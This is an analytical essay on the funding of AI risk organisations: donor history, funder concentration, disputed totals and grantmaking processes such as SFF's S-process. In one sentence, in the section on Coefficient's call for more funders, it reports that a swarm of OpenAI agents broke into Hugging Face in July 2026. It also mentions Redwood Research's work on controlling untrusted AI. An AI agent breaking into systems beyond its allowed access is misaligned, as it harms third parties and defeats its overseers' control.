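# How AI risk organisations are funded, and whether the funding gives them a reason to keep the alarm going

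## How AI risk research came to depend on donors

AI risk organisations are bodies outside the AI companies whose main work is research, policy or advocacy on severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Their staff study how to keep powerful systems under human control, test models for dangerous abilities, draft rules for governments, or campaign to stop the development of such systems. Few have much to sell, so most depend on donations, which have come mostly from a handful of people who made fortunes in technology or cryptocurrency. Critics say this gives the organisations a reason to keep raising the alarm whatever the evidence shows. Defenders answer that the staff believed in the danger before anyone paid them, that many could earn more elsewhere, and that the AI industry has more money at stake. To judge between these views, it helps to know where the money came from and whether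 the beliefs preceded it.

A safety team inside an AI company may study the same questions, but the company pays for it out of revenue and investment, and the company's management also decides what to release. In a university group, the university employs the staff and holds the money, so academic rules on hiring and spending apply even when an outside donor provides all the funding. A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, spends tax revenue and answers to ministers. These categories sometimes overlap. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was a university group funded largely by gifts, and one of its teams later left to become an independent organisation.

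Much of this work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the staff and donors came to it through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where giving and careers do the most good. In the United States the usual legal form is the 501(c)(3) charity, named after a section of the tax code. Donors may deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates for office. An organisation that wants to lobby more can set up a sister body, a 501(c)(4), which does not have that limit but whose donors get no deduction.

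### A small circle of private donors

The oldest of these organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts that it was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. An early notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, invited tax-deductible gifts by cheque, credit card or PayPal. The institute was already studying how to make an AI benevolent, but its long-term aim was still to bring about the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, by its own efforts.

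Yudkowsky came to think that a machine more intelligent than people would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to instil them, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. MIRI dates the change to between 2000 and 2003. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field's philanthropy by Campos and Schiff, dates it to 2005. Either way, the institute was still tiny, the large gifts were years away, and the new view went against the purpose for which it had first asked for money. This supports the field's defenders, but one founder's change of mind is weak evidence about the people who joined fifteen years later, when the field had salaries to offer.

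The early money came from a small group of private donors. The best known was Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and venture capitalist. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from his foundation. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, has given almost exactly as much in his own name. The circle overlapped from early on with the people building AI. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

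By April 2026 MIRI counted 4,813 contributors over its history. The largest donor it lists, the grantmaking body Open Philanthropy, accounts for $15,925,143, nearly ten times Thiel's total. The list covers only donors who wished to be recognised, and its figures include matching funds that a gift brought in, so they may exceed what each donor paid. An organisation can have thousands of small donors and still have to shrink if one large donor leaves. The term for this is funder concentration, the degree to which a field's income comes from one or a few sources.

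### Oxford, and why nobody else would pay

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University but still came to depend on donors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, according to the institute's final report, though Campos and Schiff give the year as 2003. The seed money came from James Martin, who gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, only a small portion of it went to Bostrom's project.

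*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report of the institute (FHI), is an insider's account, and Sandberg (2024) warns that it will not be unbiased. It describes the difficulties of funding the work without private money. Academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and FHI had none of these. In its first years it employed three salaried researchers besides the director. They took European Union money for a project on the ethics of human enhancement, and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about while producing what the grant required. Sandberg admits they might have to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. They also felt bound to write papers that other academics could follow, and the outside faculty members on their appointment panels wanted the same of new recruits.

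Sandberg estimates that up to 2016, 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, which administered Martin's gift, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The total was a little over £4 million across more than a decade. Amlin's £0.9 million bought a study of whether insurers who all rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together. The EU project concerned enhancement, and a later €2 million grant from the European Research Council went to the general question of how to decide under deep uncertainty. The company and the public funder were therefore willing to fund these researchers, but for work other than dangerous AI. The AI work depended on money that came with few conditions.

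The lack of other payers has a fairly simple economic explanation. If a harm may be decades away and would fall on everybody, no single customer gains enough from preventing it to pay for the research. AI companies have a reason to pay for some safety work, but a weaker one than society has. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, argues that a company at the frontier collects the rewards of a more capable system at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly borne by other people. As a funder, it has an obvious interest in the view that funders are needed, but FHI's accounts support that view for those years. Governments had no programme for the problem either; the first national AI safety institutes date from late 2023.

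It is less clear than Sandberg suggests that academic funding did AI risk research more harm than good. It pulled researchers away from the work they thought most important, but it also made them persuade referees and panel members with no prior attachment to the subject, which a like-minded donor does not require. Campos and Schiff note that the field, once it had its own money, built platforms for sharing research without formal peer review and funded people who lacked the usual academic signals of credibility. They reasonably attribute this to the newness of the subject, which had no university programmes or credentials to draw on, but it left donors with more of the judging to do.

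### Musk and Open Philanthropy

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk took part and afterwards gave the institute $10 million, about six times the total the Thiel Foundation has given MIRI. Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* that the money would fund a global research programme on keeping AI beneficial. The institute, rather than Musk, chose the projects through an open competition. CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, explained that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. This made the Future of Life Institute a grantmaker, a body that decides which applicants receive a donor's money.

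By the summer, Open Philanthropy had joined Musk as a donor. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) reported that both had funded a £1 million grant to FHI and its Cambridge counterpart, made through the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, which the headline didn't mention, would matter more than Musk as a donor.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff chose the causes and grants, using money from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Coefficient Giving dates its AI work to 2015 and says that it "jumpstarted the field", which is a large claim, since MIRI was by then fifteen years old and FHI ten. Campos and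 Schiff date the programme proper to 2016, under Holden Karnofsky. Both dates can be right if the 2015 giving was a first step. The grants that followed were on a new scale, reaching $330 million in the field by 2023, including a much-disputed $30 million to OpenAI.

That money paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research, independent researchers and the training of newcomers. It kept the old organisations going and made many new ones possible. Campos and Schiff think the effect is hard to overstate, and add that the sums let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels at once. Open Philanthropy also funded work it had doubts about. It made an early grant of $500,000 to MIRI, as it wrote at the time, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". This can be read as open-mindedness. It also showed applicants that Open Philanthropy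 was worth applying to even if it was sceptical of their work, because no other grantmaker in the field gave as much.

FHI received £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, the grants were more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had provided in total up to 2016. Sandberg describes the money as a relief because it was generous and unrestricted, came from a foundation that shared the institute's mission, and let staff expand in whatever direction they thought best.

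The early history shows that the founders did not invent a danger for pay, but it doesn't show the same for everyone who joined once the money was there. Bostrom started a book about existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew so long that he turned it into *Superintelligence*. Martin's money funded this work, but he had given it for long-range questions in general, and FHI's researchers had by then been discussing AI as a danger for years. Sandberg reports that funding rose substantially after the book's success, and a young researcher looking at the field in 2018 could see that its best-funded years had followed its best-known warning about AI.

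Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, declined to renew the last contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024, even though a large part of the 2018 grant was still unspent. The AI governance team had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, but this meant it had no university to fall back on if its donors lost interest.

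### Cryptocurrency, and the collapse of FTX

Some people who became rich through cryptocurrency shared the worry about AI, and for a few years they looked like a second source of income on Open Philanthropy's scale. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. At the quoted price, that gift was comparable in size to everything Open Philanthropy granted for AI risk up to 2023, although such a large holding of a thinly traded coin is hard to sell at that price. Buterin has also given MIRI $5.4 million, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists three anonymous Ethereum investors among the donors of $500,000 or more. One of them is at the top of the list, above Open Philanthropy.

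The largest promises came from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In early 2022 his FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund, which offered grants across the causes that effective altruists favour, including AI. FTX went bankrupt that November, and it emerged that customers' money was missing. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud.

Organisations that had counted on promised FTX grants never received them, and the bankruptcy also affected grants that had already been paid. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* mentions both. (Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving.) US bankruptcy law allows an estate to demand the return of certain payments that the failed company made, generally up to two years before it filed, so that creditors can share in them. A charity that had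 received an FTX grant in good faith and spent it on salaries might still face such a claim. It could run out of money sooner, both because the next instalment was not coming and because it had to set cash aside for lawyers.

When a rich donor's shares fall, charities ordinarily lose future gifts but keep past ones. FTX's collapse was worse because the money was never properly Bankman-Fried's to give, so past gifts could be clawed back. Jeff Kaufman, a charity director quoted by Transformer, contrasts this with possible gifts from employees of the AI company Anthropic. He says that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from equity that the employees had earned legitimately.

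Organisations varied widely in how much they relied on Bankman-Fried's money. MIRI's list of past donors includes $132,226 from his trading firm, Alameda Research, which is less than one per cent of what Open Philanthropy has given it. A new organisation that had built its first budget on money promised by the Future Fund was far more exposed. Campos and Schiff use the affair as their main evidence that a movement funded by a few wealthy people also takes on those people's risks, and they suggest that a broader base of support might have made it more resilient. The immediate effect of losing the Future Fund, however, was that the field became more dependent on its remaining large donor.

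OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, so public interest in AI danger rose steeply just as the field lost a major funder. Donor-funded organisations were behind two of the events that brought the subject into the news in 2023. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement, so charities' need for grants can hardly explain its message, but gathering the signatures took an organisation with paid staff. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy increased its grants for AI policy and governance, which had until then received much less than technical research.

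On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. For most of its history its staff had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and many outsiders thought the two were the same organisation. The new name accompanies a plan to advise many donors and pool their money in funds for particular causes, including AI. Since 2014 the organisation has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes, mostly for Tuna and Moskovitz. Other donors contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. But the joint funds it cited as models are for lead poisoning and economic growth, not AI risk. It also cited to Transformer a figure of more than $300 million from other donors over a few years, but that money was for global health and wellbeing.

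## Who gives the money now, and how the totals are counted

About a dozen grantmakers regularly pay for work on AI risk, and Coefficient Giving gives more than all the others combined. The fullest current list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, itself a small grantmaker, runs a website where people publicly post project proposals and donors choose which to fund. It keeps the bulletin for applicants and for donors deciding where to give. The table shows the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026.

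| Funder | What it is | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that spends mainly Moskovitz's and Tuna's money | $409M | $1B | Its allocation for all catastrophic risks |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page that Longview later took down |
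| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Distributes gifts from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Recommendations of its main 2026 round |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also gives to animal welfare | $30M | $100M | The upper limit of its plans for all its causes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Fund with several donors, for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M | Private communications |
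| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6M | $8M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund, until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Small grants to individuals and new projects | $1.2M | $4M | Money left in the old fund when it closed |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate from partial announcements |
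| Astralis Foundation | UK body that pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M | A goal in a job advertisement |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform on which several donors share evaluators | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that now makes small grants | $0 | $11M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M | A pledge of €50M over three to seven years |

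Manifund describes many of these numbers as best guesses. The 2026 column is less reliable than the 2025 one, which rests mostly on grants that the funders have published. Even in the 2025 column, the largest entry is uncertain because it combines two of Coefficient's public lists, $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. The lists are also incomplete. In September 2026 Coefficient said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and training for newcomers, which is more than the AI fund's list shows for all purposes. The 2025 column has no figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first eighteen months, some of it probably in 2025.

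The $1 billion that Coefficient has set aside for 2026 covers catastrophic risks of every kind, including biological ones, so it is not all for AI. By the autumn, the two public lists showed $287 million for AI that year. They left out a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control. Even counting both in full, the known AI total is only a little over $500 million.

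The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 for three years of general support, and any money BlueDot passes on to students can appear in both rows. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, and the LTFF put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. These overlaps are small beside the totals. The only one that can be traced for 2025, AISTOF's, is about 0.3% of that year's total.

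### How concentrated the money is

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, and Coefficient's $409 million is 72% of it. That share is the simplest measure of funder concentration. Economists also use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every funder's share, with each share written as a fraction. A field with a single funder scores 1, and a field with ten equal funders scores 0.1. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Coefficient's share contributes 0.722², or 0.522. Longview, the second largest, contributes 0.011, and all the others together add 0.008, for a total of about 0.54.

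Although eight of the funders in the table gave money in 2025, the inverse of the index is 1.85, which means the field is about as concentrated as if it had 1.85 funders of equal size. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US competition authorities classify a market as highly concentrated if the index is above 0.18, but they wrote the guidelines with companies competing for customers in mind.

The result does not depend much on the doubtful entries. If none of Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund went to AI, Coefficient's share would fall to 67% and the index to 0.48. If every funder carries out its plans for 2026, Coefficient's share will fall to 54% and the index to 0.33, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Astralis expect to give much more. That would be a real change, but it relies on the weaker column of the table. The index also counts each grantmaker as a separate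 source, although some share a donor. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF's main round recommended in 2026, and he is one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons.

How much a refusal from Coefficient matters depends mostly on the grantee's size. Someone who wants six months' pay to test an idea can apply to several other funders. BlueDot gives up to $200,000 to people who are changing career, the Transformative AI Fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, and about forty people at SFF each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve quick grants. But these alternatives are fairly new. The LTFF gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, then only $1.2 million in 2025. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, its appeal to donors, had argued that it was one of the few organisations serving all kinds of early-stage researchers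 outside the big laboratories. Someone refused a small grant in 2025 therefore had more trouble finding another funder than they would have had a year earlier or later.

An organisation with a payroll is in a worse position. The LTFF estimates in its appeal that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of early-career work, so thirty people would cost at least $3 million a year. SFF, the largest funder after Coefficient that takes general applications, recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants in 2025, an average of $390,000. The organisation would need nearly eight average SFF grants every year to replace what it had lost. For the largest grantees there is no replacement. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. That grant is larger than SFF's total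 for the year.

An organisation refused by one funder can't apply to many of the others. Six of the thirteen funders in the table take general applications, and those six gave about $42 million in 2025, under 8% of the total. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly look for grantees themselves. Coefficient usually does too, although it has open calls for some kinds of work.

This concentration of funding probably makes people in the field attentive to what Coefficient wants. A small sign of this is that Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants there, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he was meeting more and more misconceptions about what its catastrophic-risk team funds and why. People don't usually speculate about a funder they can do without. But they can be attentive to a funder's wishes without exaggerating a danger to please it, and the concentration figures don't show what Coefficient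 rewards.

Even when money comes from only a few donors, decisions about where it goes can draw on somewhat more varied judgement. When Moskovitz gives through SFF, twelve part-time recommenders who don't work for Coefficient advise on where the money goes, and Lightcone Commons has fifteen other evaluators. An organisation that Coefficient's staff dislike might still get Moskovitz's money by one of these routes. Its funding would still be at risk if Moskovitz lost interest or lost his fortune, the kind of risk FTX's grantees discovered in 2022.

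### Why the critics' totals differ

Critics' estimates of the money behind AI risk work range from half a billion dollars to $43 billion, mostly because they count different things. Some count only grants for work on existential risk from AI, while others include malaria treatment, donations to politicians and money that nobody has yet given.

The best-known counts are by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a persistent critic of the field. In her Techdirt review of 2023, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She drew on the funders' websites and two public donation databases. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and FTX's Future Fund. Her total excludes grants for nearer-term concerns such as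 privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs.

This total counts only past grants for AI, and it fits what the field's own historians say. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's share at $330 million by 2023, which leaves about $170 million for the other three. The Future Fund's share is the least reliable part of the count, because some of the grants it promised never reached anyone, and a tally drawn from announcements can easily include them.

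The total then more than doubled because Weiss-Blatt changed what she included. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she pointed out that two summaries of the public data, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Including it, she wrote, brought the totals closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Her review of the following year, Techdirt's *2024*, gives $1.6 billion.

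The $665 million is a valuation of the cryptocurrency that Buterin gave the institute in 2021. A gift of that size gives one organisation great freedom, so it is fair to mention. But it is money the institute received, while the rest of the count is money that grantmakers paid out, and the institute has been slow to pass it on. According to Manifund, its eight grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million, about 1% of the gift. The institute also spends money on its own campaigns, but hardly enough for the whole $665 million to count as already spent on AI risk.

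By November 2025, people arguing about the funding in public had stopped making the distinction. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was citing Weiss-Blatt's research to support his claim that distrust of AI was manufactured. The article gave her total as more than $1 billion that a few philanthropists had "poured" into efforts to study or reduce existential risk. Readers would naturally take that to mean the money had been spent.

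Some of the growth in the totals is real, however, and critics are right that the sums have become large. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-made reference page that quotes an analysis from the forum LessWrong, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, about 12% of its giving. The page gives $46 million for 2023 alone. By Manifund's count, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more in 2025 than in all eight of those years combined. The two counts use different methods, so the jump may be smaller than it appears, but any total that includes 2025 will be much higher than one that stops at 2024.

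Supporters of the field now publish a larger funding total than most of its critics do. In August 2026 Manifund opened a database called Trace, which by November listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, going back to 2007. Some entries are lump estimates; Trace itemises only 9% of AISTOF's giving, for example. Trace covers far more funders than Weiss-Blatt's four, so its larger total doesn't show that she undercounted. But it does make a figure of a billion dollars or more hard to dismiss as a critic's invention.

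The highest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. Its summary says that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic has already "deployed" $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. The $37.8 billion is a projection that depends largely on pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away shares they have not yet sold, and a pledge to charity does not commit the money to AI.

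The $5.9 billion has already been given, but most of it is not AI money either. Two-thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is Coefficient's total grants, close to what Coefficient reports having directed to all its causes by late 2025. Much of that went to global health and farm animals. The AI part is roughly $745 million, under a fifth of the $3.9 billion, if one adds the $336 million for 2017 to 2024 to Manifund's $409 million for 2025. The summary also reports $611 million in political donations. The donors it lists include Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, whose gifts to Democrats did not go to AI risk organisations, whatever their views on AI.

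The group describes its own numbers inconsistently. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti says that the groups spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", although that total includes money for mosquito nets. The summary says that 99.8% of the whole $611 million went to Democrats, while the press release applies that percentage to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The *New York Post*, in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, said the $611 million went to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. At most one of these claims can describe the same money correctly.

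Pixel Envy also notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which President Trump gave $1 million. Critics make the same kind of point about Coefficient's grantees. In both cases, a group's backers are a reason to check its arithmetic, but they don't show that it is wrong. Checking it here shows that the $5.9 billion is a reasonable estimate of how much some rich people have given away, but a poor guide to how much AI risk organisations have received.

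### Coefficient's call for more funders

Coefficient itself says the field needs more donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He argues that governments move too slowly, that their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. In his view, philanthropy can pay for expertise that benefits everybody before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the people it has trained.

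Smith supports this view with an example. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to analyse what had happened. A company in that position needs an investigator that already exists, and nobody had a commercial reason to build one years in advance. The example shows that some donor-funded work has turned out to be useful, but not how much of the rest will be.

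Coefficient has acted on the call by inviting donors who can give more than $250,000 a year to work with it. In October 2026 it also named a managing director to expand its advice to large philanthropists. It has an interest in attracting new donors, since they would bring money for its staff to direct. The technology news site TNW describes it as the largest expected beneficiary of the giving that may follow the AI companies' stock market listings.

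More donors would also not necessarily make the field less concentrated. If a new donor had added $200 million through Coefficient's funds in 2025, Coefficient's share would have risen to 79% and the Herfindahl index to 0.64. If the donor had instead set up an independent grantmaker, the index would have fallen to 0.36. Giving through Coefficient would make grantees less vulnerable to the loss of Moskovitz's fortune but even more dependent on the judgement of Coefficient's staff, and only an independent grantmaker would help applicants whom Coefficient had refused.

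New donors have been slow to arrive so far. About 95% of the 2025 money passed through five grantmakers that existed before ChatGPT made the subject famous: Coefficient, Longview, SFF, Macroscopic and the LTFF. Longview advises other people on their giving, so some of its clients may be recent converts. Even so, the public alarm of 2023 seems to have brought in fewer new donors than one would expect if sounding the alarm were an easy way to raise money. It may have had more effect on existing donors, since Coefficient's own giving grew so much.

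Organisations to fund are in short supply too. In September 2026 Coefficient opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start new organisations against catastrophic risks from AI. It offers between $200,000 and $2 million at the earliest stage and from $20 million to over $200 million for those that grow. A funder that has to advertise for recipients on this scale has more money than organisations it wants to give it to. A critic could say that the money is now creating the organisations. Coefficient would answer that it is creating them because the work needs doing, and the funding figures can't show whether it does.

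### Beside the industry's money

These sums are very small next to what investors put into AI companies. *OpenAI Raises $110 Billion & Throws In With Amazon* (Dotan and Renbarger, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, part of it conditional on later targets. The $566 million that the listed funders gave to AI risk work in 2025 is about 0.5% of that amount. OpenAI had also committed to spend more than $1 trillion on cloud computing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* cites the *Financial Times* on a "$3 trillion AI building boom" across the industry.

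These numbers support the defenders' claim that the companies have the larger financial interest. If money influences judgement, there is far more of it behind the view that AI is safe enough to sell. But the company money in this comparison is spent on data centres and chips, not on persuasion. And a nonprofit that gets most of its income from one donor has the same reason to please that donor however much OpenAI raises.

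The gap is much narrower in political funding, which is a closer comparison. Leading the Future, a committee that can spend without limit on US elections and opposes strict AI regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, according to Pixel Envy. That is less than a quarter of what the funders in the table gave that year, although most of their money paid for research and training, not elections. By October 2026 the committee had reported a quarter with no new donations, and Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, judged that committees in favour of AI safety had become a major funding force. They write for Transformer, which Coefficient funds. The industry is also divided, as Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group set up to oppose Leading the Future.

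## How a grant is decided and what the recipient must show

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) roughly estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on finding and assessing AI safety grants. If they handled the $566 million counted for 2025, each was responsible for $9 million to $19 million on average. An applicant therefore has to convince very few people, sometimes only one. The funder's method determines how many, and how much anyone else learns about the decision.

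### Grants that foundation staff find or invite

Hazell worked on AI governance grants at Coefficient for two and a half years and left in early 2026 to join Astralis. He explains that a staff member reads each proposal, investigates and, if convinced, writes a recommendation for senior colleagues to approve. The staff member can also ask for a bigger budget for one part of the project and a smaller one for another, change the length of the grant, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones.

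When staff look for grants themselves, they pick a problem that nobody is working on, write up a project and pitch it to possible founders. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes a small version of this at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a committee makes grants without applications. Because staff chose the problem, founders they invite don't need to persuade them that it matters and only have to show that they can do the work.

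The senior people who approve a grant often know less about the subject than the staff member proposing it. Hazell describes much of the staff member's job as arguing for good projects to superiors who have no time to investigate. Applicants need such an advocate, and there aren't enough of them. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough wait too long or get rejected because nobody could assess them properly. Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance partly to free staff for grants they seek out themselves.

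Coefficient publishes lists of its grants, but explains refusals privately if at all. When it turned down the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group that ran out of money in 2025, Coefficient wrote a letter praising the group's policy ideas but doubting its political skills. It gave no score and didn't say what lobbying record would have been good enough. Longview told the same group only that its donors couldn't fund all the promising projects it knew of.

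### The S-process

SFF's panel of part-time recommenders changes from round to round. Software called the S-process, short for "simulation process", combines their opinions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a place in its funding round only to applicants who have received one of its quick grants, which people called speculators can approve. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders must at least skim all of these applications, but they don't have to evaluate each one fully.

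For each application that interests them, recommenders then draw a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between. They discuss the applications and revise their curves. The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these curves determine how much money each recommender directs.

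The software then goes through the recommenders in turn. On each turn it allocates a small sum ($1,000 in the 2021 round) to the organisation where that recommender's curves show the most value, given what each organisation has already received. This repeats until the money runs out, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

Suppose Ana and Ben each direct half of $300,000, and a testing lab and a policy group have applied. For simplicity, the money is allocated in steps of $50,000. The table shows how many points of value each recommender assigns to each additional $50,000.

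| Each further $50,000 | Ana: lab | Ana: policy group | Ben: lab | Ben: policy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 9 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Fifth | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Sixth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Ana goes first and funds the lab, because its first step is worth 10 to her and the policy group's is worth 8. Ben funds the policy group. On Ana's second turn, the lab's next step is worth 9 to her and the policy group's is worth 7, because Ben has already paid for the group's first step, so she funds the lab again. On her third turn the values are 8 and 6, and she funds the lab again. Ben gives all his money to the policy group, and each organisation ends up with $150,000, although Ben thinks the lab is worth nothing.

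If the software had averaged their scores instead, the policy group would have received the first four steps, at 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, and the two organisations would have received one each of the last two, at 5 points. The lab's total would have been $50,000. If both recommenders had to approve every grant, the lab would have received nothing. But how much Ana can help the lab depends on how much money the funder trusts her to direct. Had Tallinn let her direct $50,000 and given Ben the rest, the lab would again have received $50,000.

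By design, the system generally favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). To partly offset this, the round sent about a tenth of its money through an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves.

MIRI's result that year was similar to the lab's. It received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, a panel concerned with preventing concentrations of power. The artificial average gave MIRI nothing, though this may overstate the other recommenders' doubts, since an extra dollar is worth less to an organisation already getting over a million. Two of the six recommenders on the main track were Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president. SFF's rules prevent recommenders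 from funding an organisation in which they have a conflict of interest, so neither could recommend money for MIRI.

A recommender who thinks a grant is harmful can object publicly but can't stop it. In 2025, at least two objected publicly to a grant for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000.

A round takes six to eight months from launch to results. In 2026 the main deadline was 22 April, with results due in September and payment by the end of the year. SFF publishes each recommended amount and how much of it came from each track. In 2025, nine of the twelve recommenders let it publish their names. SFF gives feedback only to successful applicants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), though rejected applicants need it more.

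The curves look more precise than the knowledge behind them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, reports that he worked well beyond the required hours as a recommender in both 2024 and 2025, but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on heuristics. The 2024 round had more than twice as many applications as the one he joined in 2021, and almost all the applicants wanted to expand, according to Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*. SFF has since added a preliminary evaluation, which should help, but hurried recommenders will probably still favour organisations they already know and work that is easy to describe.

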